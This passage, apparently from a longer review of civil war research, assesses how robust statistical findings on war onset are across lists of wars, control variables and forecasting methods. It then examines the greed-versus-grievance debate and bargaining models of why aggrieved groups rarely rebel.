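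On this reading, repression is most likely to deter rebellion when the government can hold the ground afterwards, the rebels are too weak to shelter people, and those who stay out of the rebellion can expect to be left alone. It is most likely to increase rebel recruitment when the government strikes from a distance with poor information and the rebels remain in the village afterwards. But this reading comes from comparing two wars that differ in many other respects, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Dell and Querubin cite research by Condra and colleagues, who found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgent forces were followed by more insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

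Civilians' reactions to violence also depend on who attacks them. In another Afghan study that Dell and Querubin cite, Lyall, Blair and Imai found that people harmed by American-backed forces became more favourable to the Taliban, while people harmed by the Taliban did not turn to the government to the same degree. Many Chechens also had reason to see the Russian army as an occupying force, yet insurgent attacks fell after the shelling. A hated government can still suppress a rebellion if it has enough soldiers on the spot, but Lyall's 90-day windows cannot show whether the suppression lasts after the soldiers leave.

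## How well the statistical findings hold up

The studies of Vietnam and Chechnya each cover a single war, so researchers still rely mainly on regressions across many countries to explain why some have civil wars and others do not. These regressions involve dozens of choices on which reasonable people differ, such as which wars to count and which characteristics to hold constant. Several of the best-known findings about civil war are not robust, meaning that they change considerably when researchers make those choices differently.

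### Few wars, many explanations, missing data

Fearon and Laitin analyzed 127 war starts, and Collier and Hoeffler analyzed 46 in their main regressions. A common rule of thumb for logit regression is to have at least ten events per coefficient, which would allow four or five coefficients with 46 wars and about a dozen with 127. Researchers have proposed far more explanations than that. In *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*, Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020) counted 26 variables across four influential studies, only four of which appeared in every study.

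If a researcher tested 88 variables that had nothing to do with war, about four would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Choosing a model after seeing the results makes this problem worse. Collier and Hoeffler reached their 2004 baseline model by removing insignificant variables one at a time, a procedure called stepwise deletion, and Collier and colleagues used it again in 2009. The p-values of the remaining variables are not adjusted for these deletions, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is.

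Because there are few wars to study, a single country can also have a lot of influence on the results. Ross's oil result depended on two wars in Iran, and the result on French protection would have looked much weaker with two or three more wars.

Statistics are often missing for the countries most likely to have wars. Nathan (2005) makes this point in *'The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics'*, a critique of Collier and Hoeffler. In the Penn World Tables, a standard source of income data, almost a quarter of the yearly entries for African countries from 1950 to 1988 have no GDP figure. Roughly 40% of the wars on Collier and Hoeffler's list took place in Africa. Nathan also cites an estimate that the figures for at least two thirds of countries have margins of error of about 20% to 40%, and that poorer countries have worse data. An error of that size matters little when comparing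 incomes in Chad and France, but when measuring economic growth, an error that changes from year to year can easily hide a real change of 2% or 3%.

### The same model on different lists of wars

Lists of civil wars disagree most about when the wars began. Sambanis found a correlation of only 0.42 between the starting years in one version of the Correlates of War list and those in an early version of the list kept by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where identical years would give a correlation of 1. A difference of two or three years can greatly change a regression's results. Economic growth usually falls once fighting begins, so if a list dates a war too late, a fall caused by the war will look like one of its causes.

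To measure how much this matters, Sambanis ran one model on 12 versions of war onset, using the same countries, years (1960 to 1993) and explanatory data each time. The coefficients in the table come from probit regression, a close relative of logit, and are not odds ratios.

| Characteristic | Lowest and highest estimate | Lists on which it was significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | −0.114 to −0.039 | All 12 |
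| Population | 0.076 to 0.116 | All 12 |
| Political instability | 0.131 to 0.382 | 8 |
| Mixed regime | 0.082 to 0.287 | 1 |
| Oil exporter | −0.060 to 0.371 | 1 |
| Ethnic diversity | −0.006 to 0.524 | 1 |
| Economic growth | −1.218 to 0.816 | None |
| Mountainous land | 0.001 to 0.006 | Only Correlates of War lists and one based on them |

Only income and population were significant on every list of conflicts, and the estimated effect of income was almost three times as large on some lists as on others. Ethnic diversity predicted onset when Sambanis used every conflict on the Uppsala–PRIO list with at least 25 deaths a year, but not when he used only those large enough to count as wars.

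He repeated the exercise, this time also counting wars that started while another was in progress. Population then lost its statistical significance on only one list, which had a threshold of 200 deaths and so included more small wars in small countries. This supports his suspicion that a fixed death threshold accounts for some of the link between population and war.

Extending the data to 1945–1999 strengthened the results for some of the weaker variables. Oil became significant on two of the four lists of wars that covered the longer period, and mixed regimes on most of them. But the results still depended on small decisions about the data. In regressions on the Uppsala–PRIO wars, the estimate for ethnic diversity fell from 0.42 to 0.24 when Sambanis kept 158 observations from the start of countries' records instead of dropping them.

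In *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019) argued that the lists also disagree about what counts as a single war. They define a civil war as a rupture of sovereignty, meaning a violent challenge to the government's final authority in the country. On this definition, a war ends when the rebels take power, and a new one begins if the ousted side fights on. They therefore count four wars in Afghanistan since 1978, where many lists have one. In Colombia they count one war from 1978 to 2015, whereas under a rule requiring 1,000 deaths in a year, the country would be at war only in 1985, 1992, 1994, 1996, 1999–2002 and 2004–2005.

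They recoded civil wars from 1945 to 2016 on these principles and repeated several published studies with the new list. Some of the results did not hold. Koubi and Böhmelt had found in 2014 that excluding ethnic groups was more dangerous in richer countries. When their models were rerun, this combined effect was no longer significant, and neither were the separate effects of exclusion, ethnic diversity and oil.

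The group-inequality results of Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch did much better. With the new list, the coefficients rose from 1.29 to 2.10 for the largest discriminated group, from 0.32 to 0.51 for the poorest group's income gap, and from 0.86 to 1.13 for a recent loss of power. All three remained highly significant, while ethnic diversity lost its effect. Power-sharing between ethnic elites, which had shown no effect before, was now associated with more wars. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl suggest that the inequality results held because inequality changes slowly, so a war's exact start date matters less. That does not explain why the result for a recent loss of power also held, since such a loss is sudden.

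### Testing every variable against the others

The choice of control variables can change results as much as the list of wars can. Hegre and Sambanis (2006), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset*, therefore held the definition of war and the period constant and varied the controls. They collected 88 variables from earlier studies and tested each one in regressions with many combinations of the others. There are 98,770 ways to choose three controls from 85 variables.

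The strictest way to judge these estimates is the economist Edward Leamer's extreme bounds analysis, in which a variable passes only if its effect keeps the same sign in every model, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Hegre and Sambanis used a more lenient test from another economist, Xavier Sala-i-Martin, in which a variable passes if nearly the whole distribution of its estimates lies on one side of zero.

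"Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset" (2006) tested which variables remained associated with the outbreak of conflict across many model specifications. Those that did include large populations, low income, slow growth, recent political instability, inconsistent democratic institutions, small armies, rough terrain, and neighbours that are undemocratic or prone to war. Ethnic diversity did so only for smaller armed conflicts. Most of these variables fit the opportunity explanation, but the study came before the Ethnic Power Relations data, so it could not use the best measures of political exclusion.

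The results on growth and rough terrain conflict with Sambanis's own comparison of 12 lists of civil wars, in which growth was never significant and mountains rarely were. The two studies vary different things, and a variable can be robust to changes in the controls but still depend on which list of wars is used. Calling a result "robust" therefore has limited meaning unless researchers say what they varied. Research on climate has a similar problem. Burke and colleagues reported in 2009 that warming was robustly linked to civil war in sub-Saharan Africa. Buhaug, Hegre and Strand (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Climate Variability and Civil War*, pointed out that the same analysis found no effect of rainfall, which undermined an earlier conclusion by some of Burke's co-authors.

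Critics have also questioned sensitivity analysis itself. In *The sensitivity of sensitivity analysis*, Plümper and Traunmüller (2018) created artificial data in which they knew which variables mattered and checked whether sensitivity tests could find them. The results depended heavily on the definition of robustness. No definition reliably avoided both accepting irrelevant variables and rejecting relevant ones, and some rarely used definitions did better than Sala-i-Martin's. The tests worked best when the variables had strong effects and were almost uncorrelated with each other.

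Some of the variables used to explain civil war are closely correlated. Across the countries studied by Jetter and colleagues, income has a correlation of 0.82 with life expectancy and −0.82 with infant mortality. A regression that includes all three may divide one effect among them so that none looks important. Plümper and Traunmüller advise against drawing conclusions from a variable's failure to be robust. If they are right, the variables that passed the 2006 robustness test are more informative than those that failed.

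### Seventeen billion models

Jetter and colleagues criticised extreme bounds analysis for giving a badly fitting model as much influence as a good one. They used a Bayesian method that weighs models by how well they fit the data. It starts with even odds that each variable belongs in the explanation. With 34 variables, each either in or out, there are 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible models. A computer program searches among them and updates the odds to produce a posterior inclusion probability for each variable. A value near 1 means the variable almost certainly improves the model, and a value below 0.5 means the data have lowered its odds.

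The data cover 175 countries with 98.2% of the world's population. The simplest analysis uses 34 variables measured in 1991 to predict conflict from 1992 to 2017, which reduces the danger that the conflict itself affected the measurements. Another analysis divides the data into five-year periods.

Past conflict was the most consistent predictor. In the five-year data on new conflicts with at least 25 deaths a year, the number of years at peace had an inclusion probability of 1.000. The probabilities were also high for the shares of Muslims (0.975) and Christians (0.961) in the population, and fairly high for income (0.855). In the single comparison of countries, however, only a lack of political rights (0.732) and population (0.558) exceeded 0.5, and the evidence for both was weak. For wars with at least 1,000 deaths a year, income and political institutions did not reach 0.5 in any version.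 The predictors of new wars were years at peace, the Jewish share of the population and a French colonial past.

Some of these results are weaker evidence about the causes of war than they seem. Jews make up 1% of the population in the average country and a majority only in Israel, so the result for Jewish population share probably reflects a single country. The result for former French colonies is more interesting because Collier and colleagues date the end of France's military guarantee in Africa to 1999. If these countries remained safer after that, something other than the guarantee may have protected them.

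Income may also appear less important because the model includes past conflict. If poverty helped to cause wars before 1991, a country's years of peace already reflect some of poverty's effect. Jetter and colleagues found that the estimated effect of income on civil war fell by about three quarters when they added years of peace to their model.

The search also leaves out two of the main explanations in this debate, since none of its 34 variables measures mountainous terrain or the exclusion of ethnic groups from government. It is therefore good evidence that some common results are fragile after the Cold War, but it cannot rank all the explanations.

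### Mixed regimes and violence in the score

Testing more combinations of variables does not correct for a variable that partly measures the outcome. Mixed regimes passed the test of 88 variables, but the political scientist James Vreeland argued in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (2008) that the Polity scale, which researchers use to identify them, partly records political violence.

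Polity combines ratings of how a country chooses its leaders, what limits their power, and how people take part in politics. One participation category is factional competition, which is often intense and violent. A country sliding into civil war can receive this rating and end up in the middle of the scale. It then looks like a mixed regime that had a war, although the fighting helped produce its score.

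When Vreeland removed the participation ratings and rebuilt the scale from the others, the higher risk for mixed regimes disappeared. The original measure partly records violence, so it will predict violence whichever controls a researcher adds, which also explains why the variable did so well in a sensitivity analysis. Measures of political instability may have a milder form of the same problem, because Fearon and Laitin and many later researchers built them from changes in Polity scores.

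### Comparing a country with itself

Low income predicted civil war in nearly every test that compared countries with one another, but the association is much weaker when each country is compared with itself in other years. In *Poverty and Civil War* (2010), Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol found that the association disappeared once they controlled for everything about a country that stays the same over time. It also disappeared in a separate comparison of countries from 1960 to 2000 when they added two historical variables, the death rate of European settlers and population density in 1500. They concluded that historical conditions had shaped both incomes and the risk of war.

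Their result goes further than Fearon and Laitin's own test, in which the logarithm of income remained significant. Part of the disagreement arises because such tests use little information. A logit regression that compares each country only with itself leaves out every country that never had a war, because its outcome never changes. This excludes 88 of the 161 countries on Fearon and Laitin's list, including most of the rich and peaceful ones. Sambanis also warned that these tests are very sensitive to measurement error, and found that results differed in important ways between war lists, even for variables that had been robust in ordinary regressions.

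If colonial history led to war partly by making some countries poor, controlling for it removes some of the real effect of poverty.

### Significant variables and useful forecasts

In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke tested how well the two most influential models could predict the wars they were supposed to explain. At a threshold of 50% predicted risk, Fearon and Laitin's model predicted none of the wars, and Collier and Hoeffler's predicted three out of 46. When the researchers removed each variable in turn, they found that some highly statistically significant ones added almost nothing to the models' predictive power. They concluded that research had not moved far beyond pointing to income and population.

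A variable can be statistically significant without being useful for prediction because civil war is rare. Fearon and Laitin estimated 68% higher odds of onset for mixed regimes than for autocracies. From a base rate of about 1.9% a year, that raises the risk to about 3.2%. A regression on thousands of country-years can detect the difference, but a forecaster would still predict peace in both cases.

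Lowering the threshold for a warning produces many false alarms. Suppose a model flags 80% of the country-years in which a war starts and 20% of the others. In 1,000 country-years with 19 war starts, it would catch about 15 and raise about 196 false alarms, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right. The variables may still matter, since a factor that doubles a small risk may be a real cause. But governments that choose policies by the smallest p-values may be acting on variables that make little difference.

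### Machine learning and the dispute over its accuracy

More flexible methods might do better if the problem were the simple form of the regressions. David Muchlinski and colleagues tried this in 2016 with a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. It can pick up combinations of conditions that a researcher has not specified. Using Hegre and Sambanis's data, they reported that it predicted civil war onset far better than three logit models and also predicted later African wars that the logit models missed.

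Critics challenged both claims in the same journal, *Political Analysis*, in 2019. Marcel Neunhoeffer and Sebastian Sternberg objected to the 2016 study's use of cross-validation, in which one fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The study had used the same procedure both to adjust the model and to report its accuracy, and a model chosen for doing well on certain tests will tend to look better on those tests than on new data. When Neunhoeffer and Sternberg separated the two steps, they could not reproduce the result. Simon Heuberger found problems in the data behind the forecasts of African wars. Muchlinski and colleagues defended their general case for the method. Flexible methods may or may not improve forecasts, but the dispute removes the best early evidence that they improve them dramatically.

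Today's forecasting systems combine many models and update their predictions regularly. One of the best known is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which Håvard Hegre leads at Uppsala University and PRIO. It publishes monthly forecasts of battle deaths up to three years ahead. Its highest forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were for places already at war, including Ukraine and Sudan.

Forecasts like these are useful for planning aid and are likely to be accurate, because wars tend to continue. Someone who predicted in 1999 that all 25 wars on Fearon and Laitin's list would last another year could expect to be wrong about two of them. Predicting which peaceful countries will have a new war is much harder and matters more for prevention.

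*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, looked for early signs of new conflicts in the topics of 3.8 million newspaper articles. Conflict history provided much of the model's predictive power, but the news topics also gave some useful warning in countries without recent conflict. Forecasters can therefore predict new wars better than chance, although they predict continuing ones much more accurately. A system's overall accuracy can hide this difference, since most of its correct predictions concern continuing wars and lasting peace.

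### Counting wars without studying them

Historians and others who study particular wars raise an objection that better statistics do not answer. Nathan, who researched peacemaking in Africa, complained that Collier and Hoeffler looked for the causes of civil war "without studying civil wars". Their data recorded when a war began, how long it lasted, where it happened and whether the country had fought one before, but nothing about the rebels' demands, their supporters, the events that led to the fighting or the role of neighbouring states.

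None of the variables recorded what rebels did. Collier and Hoeffler inferred extortion, for example, from the link between commodity exports and war. A proxy's meaning could also change between studies. Nathan cites the economist Christopher Cramer, who noticed that Collier and Hoeffler had used income inequality to indicate a government's potential defence spending in one paper and grievance in a later one.

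Nathan's strongest example is repression, which Collier and Hoeffler treated as a grievance and found to have no significant effect. A rebellion that the army crushes before 1,000 people have died in a year is not counted as a war. Repression could therefore provoke some rebellions and keep others from growing, and a regression would show little or no effect. The opposite results from Vietnam and Chechnya fit this explanation.

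He also showed that measuring income and growth before a war does not rule out reverse causation, because low-level fighting can damage an economy for years before it kills enough people to count as a war. Collier and Hoeffler repeated their analysis without countries' second and later wars, but this does not account for smaller-scale fighting before the first war.

Collier used Eritrea as an example of rebels who produce grievance through training, but the case shows how much a general theory can miss. Nathan replied that Eritreans had suffered mass killings and forced removals under Ethiopian rule, and that the Eritrean People's Liberation Front had tried to unite nine language groups and two religions. Training may well have strengthened a sense of injustice that the Front's fighters already had.

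A historian of Eritrea can establish that the grievances there were real but cannot tell from that war alone whether equally serious grievances elsewhere led to no war. That requires comparing countries, and Nathan offers no other way. Later researchers answered part of his objection by studying ethnic groups, villages and former fighters instead of national averages. But the group data still rely on experts' judgements, and even these studies record little about how a particular rebellion began.

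### Which correlates hold up

The grades below summarise how well each factor's association with the start of civil war has held up across different lists of wars, choices of control variables and other tests. They cover the strength of the association, not its cause.

| Correlate | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Large population | Strong | Significant on nearly every war list and robust among 88 variables, though fixed death thresholds may explain some of it |
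| Low income | Strong between countries, weak within them | Significant on every war list, but often disappears when each country is compared with itself |
| Political exclusion or recent loss of power | Strong, with fewer tests | Both national measures did better after recoding, but the search of 34 variables left exclusion out |
| Income gap of the poorest ethnic group | Moderate | Held after recoding, but depends on a map of incomes from 1990 |
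| Recent civil war | Moderate | Best predictor after the Cold War, but unstable across older war lists |
| Political instability | Moderate | Significant on 8 of 12 lists, but shares some of the Polity scale's problems |
| Undemocratic or war-prone neighbours | Moderate | Robust among 88 variables, but the other large comparisons did not include them |
| Oil exports | Weak to moderate | Results change with the war list and the period |
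| Slow growth | Weak to moderate | Robust among 88 variables, but the estimate changes sign across war lists |
| Rough terrain | Weak to moderate | Robust among 88 variables, but significant on few war lists |
| Mixed regimes | Weak | The effect disappears without the ratings that partly record violence |
| Ethnic diversity | Weak for wars, moderate for smaller conflicts | Depends on the death threshold and on small coding decisions |
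| Primary commodity exports | Weak | Sensitive to missing data and to the use of five-year periods |
| Income inequality between individuals | Weak | Most studies of onset find no effect, and the data are poor |

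## Are grievances too common to explain war?

Most of the correlates of civil war that hold up well describe opportunity, with political exclusion as the main exception. Some researchers explain this with a general argument that does not depend on any particular regression:

1. Serious grievances exist in almost every country.
2. Civil wars are rare.
3. Something that exists almost everywhere cannot distinguish the few countries and years in which wars start from all the others.
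4. Therefore grievance does not explain civil war.

Fearon and Laitin come closest to making this argument in full. They accept that grievances often motivate rebels, but say grievances are "too common to help distinguish the countries and years that see civil wars". Collier and Hoeffler make a similar point about imagined wrongs, suggesting that every society may contain groups that exaggerate their grievances.

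### How common and how rare

Grievances are common in the sense that any large country probably contains a few thousand people angry enough to fight. But not every country contains a large group whose leaders have just lost power, and studies of ethnic groups find that such groups rebel more often than others.

Fearon and Laitin's own tests assume that grievance varies across countries, since democracy could not otherwise be a proxy for it. Their null result for democracy is therefore evidence that wars do not follow grievance, not that grievance is the same everywhere.

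Civil wars are rare in any single year, but 45% of the countries in Fearon and Laitin's data had at least one between 1945 and 1999. A grievance that lasts for decades cannot by itself explain why a war began in one year and not ten years earlier, but neither can mountainous terrain, which opportunity explanations cite as a condition that favors rebellion.

Poverty and weak government are also far more common than war. Fearon and Laitin estimate that even a country at the 10th percentile of income has about a four in five chance of avoiding a new war in a given decade. If grievances are too common to explain war, the same objection should apply to weak states.

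The way researchers count wars may also favour opportunity as an explanation. Collier and Hoeffler note that rebels who overestimate their opportunity may collapse before the conflict kills enough people to count as a war. Exaggerating grievances does not cause the same early collapse, and the fighting may even give rebels genuine grievances. A list of civil wars therefore leaves out many rebellions that had too little opportunity, which could partly explain why opportunity measures do well in regressions.

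### A hundred countries

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 80 have a seriously aggrieved population and 10 have conditions in which a rebel army could survive. The two are independent, so 8 countries have both. Half of those 8 go to war, and no other country does. The table compares this world with one in which grievance is scarce and opportunity is common.

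| | Grievance common | Opportunity common |
|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved countries | 80 | 20 |
| Countries where rebellion is feasible | 10 | 80 |
| Countries with both | 8 | 16 |
| Wars | 4 | 8 |
| War rate among aggrieved countries | 5% | 40% |
| War rate among feasible countries | 40% | 10% |
| Wars if no country were aggrieved | 0 | 0 |
| Wars if rebellion were feasible nowhere | 0 | 0 |

Suppose war requires both grievance and opportunity, so that removing either one would prevent every war. If most countries have grievances but few have the opportunity to rebel, opportunity will predict war much better than grievance does. The opposite will hold if opportunity is common and grievance is rare. The causes of war are the same in both cases, and the difference in prediction comes from how many countries have each condition.

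A statistical test would make the contrast look even sharper. If the four wars in the first world had occurred in countries chosen at random, all four would have fallen among the 80 aggrieved countries about 40% of the time, so the link between grievance and war would not be statistically significant. All four would have fallen among the 10 countries where rebellion was feasible only about once in 19,000 tries, so the link between feasibility and war would be highly significant.

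A regression measures how the risk of war changes when a characteristic varies from case to case, so it provides little evidence about whether war requires a characteristic that nearly every case has. The first three premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that grievance explains little of the difference between countries in the risk of war.

The example assumes that war requires grievance, which defenders of the feasibility hypothesis would deny. Suppose instead that half of all feasible countries go to war whether or not anyone is aggrieved. The first world would then have five wars instead of four, with the extra war in one of the two feasible countries that have no serious grievance. The two theories' predictions would differ by only one war in 100 countries.

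To separate the effects of grievance and opportunity, researchers need countries where rebellion is easy and people have little to resent. If grievances are very common, few such countries exist, so researchers will struggle to show, by comparing countries, that wars would happen without grievances.

### Civil war and other kinds of violence

Aggrieved people who cannot sustain a rebel army may still riot, assassinate officials or attempt a coup. Suppose this happens in half of the first hypothetical world's 72 aggrieved countries where rebellion is not feasible. Counting the 4 civil wars, 40 countries have political violence, and all of them are aggrieved. The rate of violence is 40% both where rebellion is feasible (4 of 10 countries) and where it is not (36 of 90). In this example, opportunity has no effect on whether violence occurs but determines whether it becomes a civil war.

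Sambanis (2004) makes a similar criticism in *Using Case Studies to Expand Economic Models of Civil War*. He used 21 case studies of countries that had or avoided civil war to look for weaknesses in models that rely on economic variables. He argues that these models cannot distinguish well between civil war and other political violence, and that civil war is one phase in a cycle of violence. In his view, a model has not explained civil war unless it can explain why a country has one rather than some other kind of organised violence. The wider project included Kenya, which had sporadic ethnic violence but no full civil war.

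Sambanis calls the distinction between greed and grievance misguided, because a war arises from a mix of motives that often conflict. He also found that the models left the causal mechanisms unclear and had a problem of "unit heterogeneity", meaning that the same variable can have different effects in different countries. Twenty-one cases are too few to show how common each path to war is, but they can show that several paths lie behind one statistical pattern.

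### Proxies that fit both sides

In the example of the hundred countries, we know which are aggrieved and where rebellion is feasible. Researchers have only proxies, and many of these could indicate either condition. Collier and colleagues concede that a country's income level, income growth and dependence on commodity exports can all be interpreted as measures of motivation or of feasibility.

These choices matter because the comparison between the two explanations depends heavily on economic variables. When Collier and Hoeffler estimated their grievance model in 2004, they left out income, schooling, growth and commodity exports, which they had classed as measures of opportunity. They kept mountains and the spread of the population, remarking that non-economists often find it "plausible and inoffensive" that geography affects conflict. If they had counted low income and slow growth as economic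 grievances, the grievance model would presumably have fitted the same data much better.

Two of their other proxies are also ambiguous, though less obviously. Schooling raises what a young man can earn, but it may also change his attitudes. A scattered population is harder to police, but dispersion may also be correlated with unmeasured grievances.

Proxies for grievance are also ambiguous. A dictatorship may both anger people and be better at catching rebels, so Fearon and Laitin's null result for democracy could reflect two opposite effects that offset each other. Nathan made a similar argument about repression.

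Better proxies can reduce this problem. French military protection in Africa is hard to interpret as a grievance, and political exclusion describes a group's treatment more directly than ethnic diversity does. But exclusion can also deprive a group of officers, weapons and contacts inside the state, so it does not measure grievance alone.

### Loot and the people it attracts

Even with perfect measures, motive and opportunity would be hard to separate if opportunity changes what rebels want. Collier and colleagues discuss a 2005 article by Jeremy Weinstein on rebel recruitment. He argues that where there is plenty to loot, the people who choose to join gradually turn a rebel group into one that fights for loot, whatever its original aims.

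A rebel group's main motive can shift from grievance to greed without any fighter changing his mind. Suppose a band begins with 100 people who joined for a cause. Each year it loses a fifth of its members, regardless of motive, and takes in 60 recruits, 50 for loot and 10 for the cause. After two years it has 90 members who came for loot and 82 who came for the cause. A researcher who interviewed them then might conclude that greed had started the war, although all the original members joined for the cause.

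Collier and colleagues present Weinstein's argument as an extension of the feasibility hypothesis in which opportunity determines motive. His argument weakens explanations that treat greed as a separate cause, since greed may develop after the war has begun. But it does not show that the founders' grievances were unimportant, because without them there might have been no group for looters to join.

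Greed and grievance can also be present together from the start. In *Complex Emergencies* (2008), the conflict researcher David Keen gives the example of Arab herders in northern Sudan, whom the country's economic development had left behind. From the mid-1980s the government turned them against people in the south, and militia attacks and famine helped to empty areas where the government wanted oil. The militias took cattle, land and labour. Keen argues that their greed was closely linked to their grievances, and that the government used both.

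In this case the aggrieved looters were fighting on the government's side. Keen's main objection is that Collier's focus on rebels' motives leads people to neglect the state and its allies. He links soldiers' abuses in Sierra Leone to the government's neglect of its army before and during the war. Soldiers and rebels there sometimes collaborated, partly because attacking civilians was more profitable than fighting each other and partly because both sides included marginalised young men with similar grievances. Keen says progress there came partly from improving soldiers' conditions.

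These examples suggest that the same complaint can motivate fighters on either side of a war, as it seems to have done among those Humphreys and Weinstein surveyed in Sierra Leone. But they do not show how often this happens. Keen acknowledges that a true theory would have to predict when such links between greed and grievance matter, which he leaves for further work.

Keen also credits Collier with drawing attention to greed and with challenging the idea that every war is unique. Michael Barnett goes further in *Putting the Complex into Complex Emergencies*, his review of Keen's book for African Arguments. He argues that researchers like Collier did a service by making others identify the main causes of war, and that Keen overlooks later work by Fearon, Laitin and Kalyvas.

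Collier and Keen disagree more about whether to ask rebels what they want than about statistics. Collier thought that rebels would always claim to have grievances, even when they were fighting for money. Keen calls it arrogant to prefer statistics to people's own accounts for this reason, because doing so can prevent a peace settlement that deals with the underlying grievances. Collier's suspicion is reasonable, since rebels have an incentive to present their cause as just, but a stated grievance can be both useful propaganda and true. Keen (2012) later preferred Frances Stewart's work on inequality between groups, partly because it takes account of how abusive forces linked to the government create grievances.

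### Weak states that govern badly

In real countries, unlike in the hundred-country example, grievance and opportunity are probably not independent, because a government that cannot control its territory often cannot control its own soldiers and officials either. Fearon and Laitin accept that the weakness that makes rebellion feasible can also give people a reason to rebel.

Suppose that all 10 countries where rebellion is feasible are among the 80 aggrieved ones because their governments are both weak and abusive. Half of these 10 countries go to war whether war requires both grievance and feasibility or only feasibility. Both theories predict five wars, so no comparison of these countries could show which is right.

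Fearon finds that countries with unusually poor governance for their income have more wars, but this finding has the same ambiguity. A corrupt and incompetent government is easier to fight, but it also gives people more grievances, and his result does not show which of these explains why the quality of government matters.

Researchers can make progress by studying cases where political exclusion and state weakness do not occur together, such as a well-organised state that excludes a large group, or a weak one that shares power fairly. Comparing ethnic groups within one country is useful for this reason, although the government may still be able to reach some groups more easily than others.

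### What the argument gets right

None of these problems refutes Fearon and Laitin's narrower claim about where and when wars start. Someone deciding where to send peacekeepers needs to know what distinguishes dangerous countries from safe ones, and a condition that 80 of 100 countries share doesn't help much.

Policies that make rebellion harder could also prevent as many wars while covering fewer countries. In the first imaginary world, a policymaker who does not know where rebellion is feasible would have to relieve grievances in 40 of the 80 aggrieved countries to halve the expected number of wars. Making rebellion impossible in 5 of the 10 countries where it is feasible would have the same effect. But a policymaker who knows where rebellion is feasible could also halve the number of wars by relieving grievances in 4 of the 8 countries that have both conditions. Knowing where rebellion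 is feasible therefore helps a policymaker choose where to act, but whether to act on feasibility or grievance depends on which is easier to change and on what else the policy would do.

Collier and colleagues favour making war harder, and there are good reasons to take this seriously. Civil wars usually last for years, rebels seldom win, and the people they claim to fight for often suffer most. Collier and colleagues therefore think rebellion is much more likely to bring devastation than justice. They also think governments should remedy justified grievances whether or not these might lead to war. This has a practical advantage, because a government that listens only to groups that might take up arms gives other groups a reason to threaten violence.

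Making rebellion harder can leave the original grievances in place, and some ways of doing it can backfire, as American bombing did in South Vietnam. If the grievances behind the war in Côte d'Ivoire existed before French protection ended, that protection had contained them without resolving them.

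## Why aggrieved groups that could fight usually do not

In the example of the hundred countries, half of those with both a grievance and the means to fight stayed at peace. Real groups fight even less often. Few ethnic groups that suffer discrimination rebel in any given year. One explanation is that war destroys lives and property, so a government and a rebel group can usually both gain by settling beforehand. On this view, war requires a motive, an army and something that prevents a settlement.

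Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this argument about wars between states, but it carries over to rebellion. Suppose a government and a rebel group dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The rebels have a 40% chance of winning, and the fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth

0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the rebels

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the government

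Suppose the prize is worth 100, and war, after its costs, is worth an average of 30 to the rebels and 50 to the government. Both sides should then prefer any deal that gives the rebels between 30 and 50 to fighting. If *p* is the rebels' chance of winning and *c*ᵣ and *c*ɢ are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*ᵣ to *p* + *c*ɢ. Its width is the sum of the costs, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

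The result assumes that the two sides agree on who would probably win, that neither prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value, and that they can divide the prize.

If foreign weapons raise the rebels' chance of winning to 60%, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war moves to between 50 and 70. The rebels can now demand more, but neither side has a new reason to fight. Morgan and Reinhardt (2014), in *Commodity Price Volatility and Civil Conflict*, argue that research on commodities and war produced contradictory results because it neglected this point. In their view, an advantage that both sides can see should increase concessions rather than conflict.

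A stronger grievance doesn't rule out a deal either. The formula measures each side's costs relative to how much it values the prize, so if the rebels come to care twice as much, their cost falls from 10 to 5 and the range of deals both sides would accept narrows to between 35 and 50.

Peace does not require fair terms. If a group has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and fighting would bring it losses worth 10, it can expect to end up worse off by fighting. The government therefore need not offer it anything to prevent a rebellion, and its members may stay peaceful even if they are as aggrieved as people who rebel elsewhere.

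### Hidden strength

If the rebels think they have a 70% chance of winning, the government thinks they have a 40% chance, and each side expects to lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting, the rebels will want at least 60% and the government will give at most 50%. No deal is possible when the rebels' estimate exceeds the government's by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 20 percentage points.

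Fearon pointed out that disagreement about who would win cannot by itself explain a war, since the two sides could compare what they know. But each side has a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Insurgents probably face an extreme form of this problem, because a band that survives by hiding cannot easily show how strong it is.

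A government that cannot tell a strong group from a weak one may rationally risk war. Suppose a strong group would win half the time and a weak one a fifth of the time, with costs of 10 to each side as before. The strong group will settle for 40 and the weak one for 10. An offer of 40 ensures peace and leaves the government 60. An offer of 10 leaves it 90 if the group is weak, but a strong group will fight, and war against a strong group is worth only 40 to the government. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the group is strong, the low offer is worth

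0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75

The government does better on average with the low offer, even though that offer carries a 30% risk of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off.

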